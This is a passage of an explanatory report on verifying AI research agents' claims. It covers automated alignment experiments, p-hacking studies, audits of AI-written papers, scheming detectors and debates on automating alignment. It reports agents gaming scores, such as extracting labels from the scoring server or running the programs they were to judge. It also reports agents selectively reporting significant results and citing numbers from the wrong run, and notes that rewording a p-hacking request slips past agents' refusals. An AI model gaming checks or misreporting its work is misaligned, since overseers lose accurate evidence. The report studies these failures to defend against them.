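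The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some agents trained models from many random seeds, kept the best and used it to train the next. Others extracted the correct labels from the scoring server by submitting their predictions twice, with one answer changed, and comparing the scores.

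The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries, but the agents kept finding new tricks after the researchers patched the set-up. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues had also prepared a second test set for each task, using different sources or harder problems. Some shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on that set too, so a good score on new data did not show that the strong model had learned from its teacher.

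To see whether honest gains carried over, Wen and colleagues took two methods that agents had found on the chat data and applied them to the mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method. The full report calls it only one of the best and identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tried in production. The researchers suspect that their way of drawing out the model's preferences was too simple. Outsiders can rerun the experiments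 on the small public models because the code is available, but they can't check this explanation without Anthropic's models and data.

### Ten alignment failures

In an experiment published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues followed up this work with a broader set of measures. Their agents worked on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each alignment failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score on each was how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, compared with 60% under an ordinary average.

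The table gives the agents' best score for each failure in the main runs and compares it with ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each idea.

| Alignment failure | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Human ideas | Hours before the agents passed the best human idea |
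|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal) | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | none | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | none | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | none | – |
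| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken view) | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents saw a score after every attempt, while the researchers each submitted a proposal and never learned its score. The geometric mean heavily penalizes a single blind attempt, and on three of the seven failures no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

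In Anthropic's example, which concerns deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human idea. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that anyone who claims superhuman results disclose who or what the agent was measured against and how they obtained that baseline. Anthropic disclosed this, so readers can see how uneven the comparison was.

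The evidence that the gains hold on new data is stronger. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then picked one leading method per failure and found that the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. Nobody had used Petri to choose the methods, and they beat the untrained model in almost every case.

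For deception, however, the gains on Petri were much smaller than on the benchmarks. The untrained model scored 7.5 and the winning method 5.7, which is about 28% of the way to a perfect 1, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the benchmark ranking scored 5.4, so moving from the middle to the top of that ranking brought no visible gain on Petri. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods this way on each of two failures, and they leave the explanation open.

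When a team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two unseen benchmarks, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Rerunning the method on the first benchmark would have confirmed the 70.9% but would not have shown that the improvement largely failed to carry over to the other two.

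The check on general abilities shows how weak an absence claim can be. A method failed only if the trained model scored clearly below the original on a capability test, and with 200 to 300 questions per test, this took a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed the instruction-following test, although all ten lowered the score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If the methods had no effect on this ability and the results were independent, all ten scores would drop about once in a thousand times. The results aren't fully independent, because they share test questions and some base models, but the pattern suggests that the methods do reduce this ability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse.

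The approach was also tried on a much more capable system, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of Anthropic's alignment training, with Claude Sonnet 5 creating the training data. In about 60 hours and some 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. But the agent was now optimising its Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and it covered only the ten failures under study. The early version of Opus 4.8 isn't public, so only Anthropic can rerun this part.

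### How many public claims can outsiders check?

Anthropic published far more detail about these studies than developers usually give for the claims they make when releasing a model. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined whether readers could validate such claims using only what the developers had released alongside them. It audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21%, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the context in which the developer had run the evaluation.

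An outsider has to take the other 79% of claims on trust, so for that reader they are close to cheap talk, though they may be true. Some of the 21% might still fail a rerun, since a claim can be precise, well documented and wrong.

Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept. It covers about five claims per developer, too few to rank the developers. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of all such claims, the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 33%. The paper has a single author, and another reader might disagree about which wording is too ambiguous to check.

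*From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit with a looser standard, found a higher share. Mahule rated 412 claims from model descriptions on Hugging Face and from reports by HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, on a three-point scale, and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two audits measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but in both, most claims lack the support a careful reader would need.

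Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to address the failures in the audit. Developers could easily fix two of them, the wording and the description of the procedure. Access is harder to fix, partly because publishing test questions lets future models train on them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal, would have developers explain how they balance openness against security and misuse risks, what restrictions kept results from publication, and whether they tested the released model or an earlier version. If the tests used an earlier version, even a perfect rerun would provide little evidence about the model now in use.

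## Selective reporting by AI research agents

If a treatment has no effect, about one test in twenty will produce a p-value below 0.05, the usual bar for calling a result statistically significant. An agent that runs 30 independent tests of effects that don't exist will get at least one significant result 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). Human researchers can do the same, a practice called p-hacking, but 30 analyses might take a person weeks. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs its own code) can finish them in minutes. If it reports only the best one, anyone who reruns that analysis on the same data will get the same number without learning about the other 29.

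A reader who knew about the other 29 tests could demand a p-value below 0.0017 (0.05 ÷ 30), which would bring the risk of a false alarm back to about 5%. The theory predicts that a sender who gains from significant results won't mention the other tests.

### Asking for a finding where there is none

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme, each with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect on any of the 18 outcomes measured. The prompt asked each AI agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the exact regression. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

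Luna's errors came from choosing the analysis after looking at the data. The analyses themselves were sound, because when the researchers ran them on fresh data with no effect, the results were significant only 4% to 6% of the time, as they should be. Testing 18 independent outcomes once each would give at least one significant result 60% of the time, so Luna's 98% rate implies a wider search, for instance through subgroups and alternative regressions.

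Gunsilius and colleagues also gave Luna data from a 1994 study of 410 fast-food restaurants, which examined how a minimum-wage rise in New Jersey affected employment. They asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Over about 3,000 runs on random subsets of the restaurants, the reported p-values bunched just below 0.05. Luna was 2 to 12.6 times as likely to pick a particular measure of employment, or a particular way of handling restaurant chains, when that option gave the most significant result. Luna also had a default measure, non-managerial staff only, which it used 39% of the time even when another measure gave a stronger result. Two AI reviewers rated 99.5% of the analyses as methodologically sound, so a reader who saw only one analysis would have found little to object to.

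Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selection on the same task. In one run it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs, but disguising the data made almost no difference. The same model reported significant findings in 74% of the trials with no effect, so its behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

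It can also be hard to tell what an agent is selecting for. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which agents played people with strong views on immigration and analysed whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents in the anti-immigration role reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 in the pro-immigration role reported a significant positive one. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result that suited its role. But when a prompt written as if by a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked Luna to lead with its most compelling finding, Luna tried six outcomes and led with the one that had the clearest negative effect. It had selected for statistical strength, even though the result went against the think tank's politics.

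In all these experiments somebody had asked for a striking result, and people also do this in practice. Meta has an agent that helps its staff analyse A/B tests, in which different groups of users see different versions of a product. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report that in a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. One user said that the experiment would be significant without a certain date and asked for valid reasons to remove it. Requests like this occasionally worked. Daley and colleagues give no rate, but they cite a study by Asher and colleagues (2026), which found that rewording a request to p-hack as a request for a justification gets coding agents past their refusals.

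### Numbers from the wrong run

Agents also select among training runs. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case study by Owen, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Removing out-of-scope selection eliminated most of the claimed improvement.

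Other wrong numbers look more like poor bookkeeping. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers by five autonomous research systems, on tasks where a fixed program scores each solution. They reran the submitted code and compared the results with the papers. For Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2, only 5 of 12 scores matched. In four of the seven failures, the component that writes the paper had received scores from several stages and reported one from a different version of the code. For example, one paper reported 25.39 for code that scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but one of the four papers reported a score 4.7% below what its code had earned, which a sender trying to impress readers would not do.

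Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined where such numbers come from. They used a public benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. Most failures came from mismatches between the paper and the work behind it, and the judge rarely found overt cheating, such as hard-coded results. The researchers then labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. Of the claims without proper support, about four in five used a number that existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run.

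The obvious automated test, searching the agent's files for the reported number, would accept 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. The labels don't show how many of these errors favoured the agent, so they can't separate selective reporting from carelessness. The pass rate is also uncertain, since a second AI judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

### Agents that reported failure

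In a smaller study, agents undersold their projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, rejected their own hypotheses and presented the negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats.

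The researchers who wrote the two original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, so their negative results were weak evidence. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two projects are too few to show how often agents behave like this, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. But the study shows that agents don't always push for a positive result, even when their goal is a publishable paper.

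In safety research, a weak negative result can favor the agent reporting it. The desired finding is often that nothing went wrong, and an agent can get that finding by testing too little. Readers therefore need to know how likely the test was to find a problem if one existed, as well as how many tests the agent ran.

### Logs of every run

The most direct way to reveal N, the number of results the sender chose from, is to record every run with software the agent can't control. Meta audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, and for exclusions added or experiments extended after the results were seen. Daley and colleagues don't report how much p-hacking the audits catch or prevent. A record alone doesn't stop selection, since InnovationEval's agents selected results even though they left transcripts.

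Agents sometimes count their own tests and correct for them. In the trials with no effect, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing, for a median of 312 to 378 tests by their own count. But they never returned the corrected number as the headline result, and only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings gave it in their opening.

Sol's count of its own analyses also varied widely. In the minimum-wage task, it counted 26 analyses and applied a standard correction for multiple testing, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Across runs on subsets of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. In 49 runs on simulated datasets with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis each time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and for none in the other nine. Whether a finding stayed statistically significant depended partly on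 whether Sol applied a correction.

A complete log can also understate the problem. Suppose an agent looks at average employment among teenagers and adults, sees a bigger change among teenagers and tests only teenagers. The log contains a single test, but the agent would have tested adults if the data had looked different. If it always picks the group with the stronger result, and the groups are independent, it will get a false positive 9.75% of the time instead of 5%. Gunsilius and colleagues found that 97.9% of Luna's minimum-wage runs included some analysis before the agent wrote any script, so a log of finished scripts would miss much of the search.

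A sender can also run experiments outside the log, for example by trying 30 versions on another machine and then running the best one in the logged environment. If the team controls all the computing power the agent can use, it can check for this by comparing the amount consumed with the amount the log accounts for. An outside reader usually can't make that comparison, and a developer could run 20 agents, log each one perfectly and publish only one log. Kirgis and colleagues similarly point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers for peer review, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest.

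### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require knowing N. The method reruns the agent on other versions of the data to measure how much the agent's choice of analysis depends on the result.

The agent first analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with a p-value. The researchers then draw random subsets of the data and run the agent's code on each. They sort the subsets into those where the analysis looks at least as significant as in the original report and those where it looks less so. On subsets from each group, they start a fresh copy of the agent with the original prompt and note whether it chooses the same analysis. If a is the share of favourable subsets on which it does, and b the share of the others, the corrected p-value is

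pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If a equals b, the agent's choice didn't depend on the result and p stays the same. In the think-tank example, p was 0.0123 before correction. Luna chose its original analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsets and 32 of 500 others, so a was 15.8% and b was 6.4%. The corrected p-value was 0.03, which was still significant. In the minimum-wage example, the correction raised p from 0.025 to 0.043, but after allowing for the limited number of reruns, the researchers could no longer call the result significant.

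The table shows how often Luna's own p-value and the replay test indicated an effect, compared with a test of one outcome that the researchers chose in advance.

| Data | Luna's own p-value | Replay test | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Three real studies with a fake treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
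| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removes nearly all the excess false positives, but it also misses some real effects that a test fixed in advance would have found. In the simulated trials with no effect, the agent never chose 19 of the 99 analyses again, so the researchers had to treat those findings as not significant.

It also takes between 240 and 640 reruns for each finding in these simulations. This is affordable when the agent only analyses a spreadsheet, but 240 reruns of the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues, at about $18,000 each, would cost more than $4 million.

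The method assumes that the agent's code does what the agent claims and that the agent describes its analysis accurately, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". They also assume that whoever wrote the prompt did so without seeing results. A sender could run the agent 20 times on the full data and submit the most significant report. The replays would measure selection within a single run but miss the choice among the 20. An agent could also behave differently if it recognised a replay. In early experiments, agents noticed when the description of the data didn't match the subset they had received, so the researchers had to edit the descriptions.

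### Committing before the results exist

Preregistration addresses the problem earlier by having researchers publish a dated plan before they know the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that studies of how AI agents behave need it more than most research, because an extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers can vary the model, the prompt, the settings and the rules for discarding answers. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it, under 2,430 combinations of such choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. By choosing the right combinations, a researcher could truthfully report consistent anchoring in three models from different families.

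Vaccaro's preregistration template asks for the exact model version, the full prompts, the statistical tests, the rules for excluding answers, and the number of prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. She does not test whether it reduces selective reporting. Preregistered studies with human subjects tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, though researchers who preregister may differ in other ways too. Readers can't verify the reported number of earlier trials without a log, and anyone who can run the whole experiment in an afternoon can run it first and register the plan afterwards.

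Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, try to close that loophole by tying the plan to a model that nobody can use yet. Researchers finalize their procedure using current models, publish it with precise criteria for which future models qualify, and run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. A prompt that produces the desired answer on one model often fails on the next.

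The test of the protocol used two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, which should be none, and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two consecutive days, which was about half the time in the data. It covered 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a result as a "hack" if it was at least three percentage points above the truth. The next model failed to reproduce the hack in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the calories. When the researcher strategically picked which combination to preregister, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks.

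Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment. Seven of the 11 combinations had hacked the previous model, and six of those seven failed on the first eligible new model, Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%, even if the cases were independent.

The low bar for a hack also makes the calorie result hard to interpret. The calorie test used 100 pairs of days, and a fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses 31% of the time. If the hacks were pure luck, a fresh test would fail to repeat about 69% of them, close to the 72.7% the researchers found. The protocol is still useful against luck, which most selective reporting relies on, but the calorie figure is weaker evidence that it stops a prompt that biases every model in the same direction.

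A sender can also preregister several plans. If each hack has a 27% chance of carrying over to the next model, and the chances are independent, at least one of five will carry over about 80% of the time. A reader would learn of the other four only by searching the registry. A laboratory may also be able to test its own next model long before release, so it might already have access to the model when the plan becomes public. To rule that out, it would have to name another developer's model or publish the plan before training begins.

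### Chains from claim to source

An evidence chain links each claim in a paper to the record that supports it. Meng and colleagues built a research system, ScientistOne, around this idea. As ScientistOne drafts a paper, it tags each factual claim with a source, such as a line in the experiment log, a score file or a retrieved reference. A program checks that the tagged sources exist and that the main score matches the record. Another component then compares the finished draft with its sources, and the system rewrites or deletes claims that lack support.

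In the audit of 75 papers, all 12 of ScientistOne's checkable scores matched a rerun, and none of its 337 references was invented, compared with 21% of the references for one of the other systems. Of the 639 numerical claims in ScientistOne's papers, 627 matched their log lines, and most of the other 12 were false alarms. One of its 15 papers described a method involving a language model, but the code didn't include one. Meng and colleagues designed both the system and the audit, and had to adapt the four rival systems to tasks those systems weren't built for, so the comparison favours ScientistOne to an unknown degree.

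Other designs apply the same idea at different stages. *EviGraph* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its hypotheses, experiments, findings and claims in a linked graph and writes the paper only when every claim it retains has a valid chain in the graph. *Beyond the Text* (2026) proposes checking finished papers against both the code and the evidence from running it. At Meta, ordinary code calculates every number in a report's tables and figures, and the reporting tool rejects a report if a required section is empty or a table doesn't link to its source. The required sections also make it harder for the agent to leave out an unfavourable result.

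For papers without such links, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that uses each number's value and the surrounding text to look for the result it refers to. Human annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only 23% of all claims, and more than half of the rest were also traceable, so a reader who assumed the worst about every uncertified number would be wrong more often than not.

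Evidence chains are good at catching the errors that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, where a number comes from a different run. They do little about selection, because a cherry-picked result also has a real source. EviGraph's rule covers only the claims the agent retains. ScientistOne explores many solutions in parallel and writes up the highest-scoring one that its checks haven't flagged for breaking the rules. This does little harm on tasks where rerunning a solution gives nearly the same score each time. On a noisy test of honesty, the highest score would partly reflect luck. A reader could trace that score to a real run but wouldn't know how many other runs there were unless the chain also led to a log of them all.

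## Conceptual arguments and overall safety assessments

Even with a complete and honest log of an agent's experiments, a reader needs an argument to decide what the results mean for a more capable model that nobody has tested. Claims about which threats matter and how several pieces of evidence add up also need arguments. The sender usually withholds nothing, because the whole argument is on the page, but the reader may still be unable to tell whether it is right.

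### An argument with nothing left out

Suppose an AI research agent argues that a new model is not scheming. The agent's team trained 50 copies of a smaller model to hide a goal, and a detector that reads a model's internal activity caught 48 of them. The same detector flagged nothing in the new model. The agent concludes that the chance of scheming is below 1%, and its report sets out every step.

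| Step in the argument | What a reader can check | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The detector caught 48 of 50 trained schemers | The logs, or a rerun | Almost nothing |
| Earlier work found the same internal pattern in other models | Whether the cited paper exists and reports this | Whether it really is the same pattern |
| The detector responds to the aim, not to a side effect of the training | A prediction: it should also catch copies that acquired the aim through different training | How different the training has to be |
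| No model can hide its aim from the detector and still act on it | One counterexample would refute this | Whether anyone searched hard enough for one |
| A model that began scheming unprompted would represent its aim as the trained copies do | Nothing at present | All of it |
| The chance of scheming is therefore below 1% | The arithmetic | The starting probability and the weight of each step |

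The conclusion depends mostly on the fifth step. Suppose the team began with a 10% chance that the model was scheming, and the detector never gives false alarms. If the fifth step is true, the clean result lowers the chance to 0.4%. If it is false and the detector misses every natural schemer, the chance stays at 10%. A reader who is 95% sure of the step ends up just under 1%, as the agent did, and a reader who is 50% sure ends up at 5.5%. They can differ this much while agreeing on every log, citation and prediction in the report.

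Skepticism does not help either of them, because this agent left nothing out. An agent can write the fifth step in the same words whether or not the step is true, so the step is cheap talk, even though hard evidence surrounds it. A team that assumed the worst about every such step would reject sound arguments along with unsound ones, and an agent with a sound argument would have no way to show that it was sound. More time and skill would let a reader follow a thirty-page proof, but two experts could spend a year on the fifth step and still disagree.

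### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Carlsmith divides research by how people can judge it. Some work aims to improve a metric, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text or how often it cheats on tests. Much of the rest resembles normal science, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed, what its result means and what to try next. These questions are less precise, but people have a fairly good record of answering them with the help of experiments and mathematics. In conceptual work neither helps much, so people have to judge claims by thinking and arguing about them. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last much longer than in normal science.

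The tools available to judge a piece of work determine which of these groups it belongs to, however much abstract thought went into it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made testable predictions, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. Work can move between groups. Early papers on debate between AI systems were conceptual when they appeared, but researchers can now test some of their claims.

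Carlsmith wants AI systems to automate the testable work first, and he thinks much of alignment research is testable. He aims for a system that safely matches the best human alignment researchers, and he is cautiously optimistic that reaching this target won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Large numbers of automated researchers could then improve the methods people use to judge conceptual work.

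Some of those methods examine the work itself, for example by having AI systems criticise it, and others examine the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. Similarly, researchers could study how an AI system's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, and examine its internal activity for signs of deception. If this worked, a team could have grounds for trusting an argument it could not assess directly.

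He acknowledges that experiments on these methods are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where there are no known answers to check against. He also expects safe superintelligence to require some conceptual work that nobody can test, and any safety case, even for the first automated researchers, to be partly conceptual because somebody has to fit the evidence together. His plan therefore replaces many untestable judgements with one large one, that a system that proved reliable wherever people could check it will also be reliable elsewhere. That is a smaller burden, provided people can learn from the experiments when to expect reliability to carry over.

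### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that ordinary science already depends heavily on conceptual work. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found two figures, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating either experiment would give the same figure. Wentworth thinks one of them falsely assumes that a messenger has been reabsorbed once it has cleared the gap between the cells. The researchers may never have noticed they were assuming this. He suspects that some alignment experiments also fail to measure what their authors think they measure, though he can't say in advance which ones.

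Carlsmith answered that once somebody proposes this explanation, others can test it. Wentworth agreed, but pointed out that a research team also needs to know when something is missing. If an AI reviewer names a missing idea, the team can usually check whether it matters, but the team can't check a report that nothing is missing. Experiments have the same asymmetry between finding a flaw and finding none.

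In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth argued that disaster is more likely to come from "slop" than from scheming. Early AIs would produce flawed alignment research that looks sound, and developers who couldn't spot the flaws would rely on it to build superintelligence.

Carlsmith noted that poor conceptual thinking would also hold back biology and AI development, so companies have strong commercial reasons to fix it. Wentworth came closer to Carlsmith's view here, roughly agreeing that a training method that failed at conceptual work would also do poorly at ordinary science. That leaves the question of what makes alignment harder than other fields. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes people can safely observe. Researchers can train a model to see whether a new method speeds up learning,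 but they can't safely give a powerful model the chance to seize control to see whether it would.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and missed errors

Bowkis and colleagues develop this worry using a distinction from Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic. Experts can verify success on crisp tasks, while fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria for success. Most tasks lie between the two, and a task that looks crisp, such as running an automated attack on a model, still requires deciding which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

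Fuzziness alone does little harm. People can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though they can't write down exact criteria. Fuzzy tasks become dangerous when human judgement on them is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues put two such tasks at the centre of any overall safety assessment: deciding how much can be inferred from proxies, such as honesty tests, about the alignment of a system that nobody can safely test under real conditions, and combining pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

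They concede that human scientists also make such mistakes, sometimes for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted an ether that carried light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to drop it. Physicists could correct the error because they could keep testing. If an alignment team wrongly concludes that a model is safe, the correction may come only after the model is in use.

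Errors may be harder to find in an AI agent's work mainly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the rest. Suppose agents make 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones in every hundred papers, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 1 obvious error and 8 subtle ones remain. Reviewers then catch an average of 2.5 of the 9 errors, or 28%, compared with 55% before training.

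The papers have improved, because 6.5 errors get past review instead of 9. But a team that still believes its reviewers catch 55% of errors will see them find 2.5 and conclude that about 2 remain, not 6.5. If the agents also write ten times as many papers, 65 errors get past review instead of 9, even if the reviewers don't work faster or less carefully.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. When agents start inventing their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that tries to improve results on it.

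How often any of this happens is unknown. Bowkis and colleagues cite errors in current systems, such as false proofs and cheating on impossible coding tasks, but these come mostly from tasks where somebody could check the answer. Their claim that errors will be worse on uncheckable tasks is a conceptual argument that rests on a judgement about how far the checkable cases generalise.

### Three tests and one shared flaw

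Suppose a team has three tests for a dangerous property, and each test misses it 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss it 0.1% of the time. But suppose half of each test's misses come from one shared flaw, such as relying on the model not to recognise tests. Then that flaw makes all three tests fail together 5% of the time. Adding the rare cases in which they all fail for separate reasons brings the total to just over 5%, about fifty times the first figure.

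If the team initially put the chance that the model had the property at 10%, three clean tests would lower it to about 0.01% if their errors were independent, and to about 0.55% with the shared flaw. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the flaw keeps the combined miss rate from falling below 5%. Adding one test that also misses 10% of the time but doesn't share the flaw would lower the combined miss rate to 0.5%.

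The shared flaw matters even if the team isn't sure it exists. If the team gives a 90% chance that its tests are independent and a 10% chance that they share the flaw, the combined miss rate is about 0.6%, six times the rate for independent tests. Most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the team has misunderstood how its tests are related.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an example of ten papers that all suggest a new model is not scheming. Each may be correct given its assumptions, but all ten may assume the persona selection model, the theory that training selects one of the characters a model learned to imitate from text. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail at once. Bowkis and colleagues attribute such shared errors to agents with the same training, human reviewers with the same biases, and common methods and assumptions. The relations between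 papers' errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at the same time.

Comparing papers two at a time won't always reveal that they are dependent. Suppose each of three papers is right half the time, and either none or exactly two of them are right. Any two papers look independent, but all three are wrong 25% of the time, instead of the 12.5% expected if they were independent.

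An overall safety assessment would be easier to put together from fewer papers. But if an agent chooses them, it is selecting K results from N, and the team has to trust its judgement about which papers matter. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed drawing the relations between pieces of evidence as a network of probabilities. This makes the assumptions visible, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities, and the network won't include a flaw that nobody has thought of.

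### The case for going ahead

Leike gave a more hopeful view in January 2026, four months before the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. In *Alignment is not solved*, he concedes that his colleagues made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though much of their 2025 work focused on overseeing capable systems on those tasks. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had nothing to improve.

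Leike argues that automation can go ahead anyway. Researchers have already found ways to score work in several parts of the field, including weak-to-strong training and automated audits such as Petri's. Elsewhere they could write a grading rubric, optimise against it and refine it until it became hard to cheat. If agents lack research taste, meaning a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, developers could collect examples of good taste and train on them. Agents could also try many things, keep the interesting findings and replicate those many times. He says decisions of taste take up only a very small part of his team's research time. His goal is an automated researcher that is as good as his team and whose work the team could still read. That researcher would then work on aligning superintelligence.

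Several of these remedies work only against luck and cheating. Replication, for example, would have confirmed both of Wentworth's figures. When agents try many ideas and keep the interesting ones, the selection relies on the same judgement that is in doubt, so a wider search gives merely convincing ideas more chances to get through. The weak-to-strong experiment suggested that refining a rubric may not stop cheating either. The time a judgement takes also does not indicate how much depends on it. The fifth step of the argument about the detector is a single sentence, but it determines whether the risk is 0.4% or 10%.

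Leike's stronger point is that his team doesn't need a perfect judge right away. If experts can read a human-level system's work, they can catch some of its errors, change the instructions and try again, as supervisors do with students.

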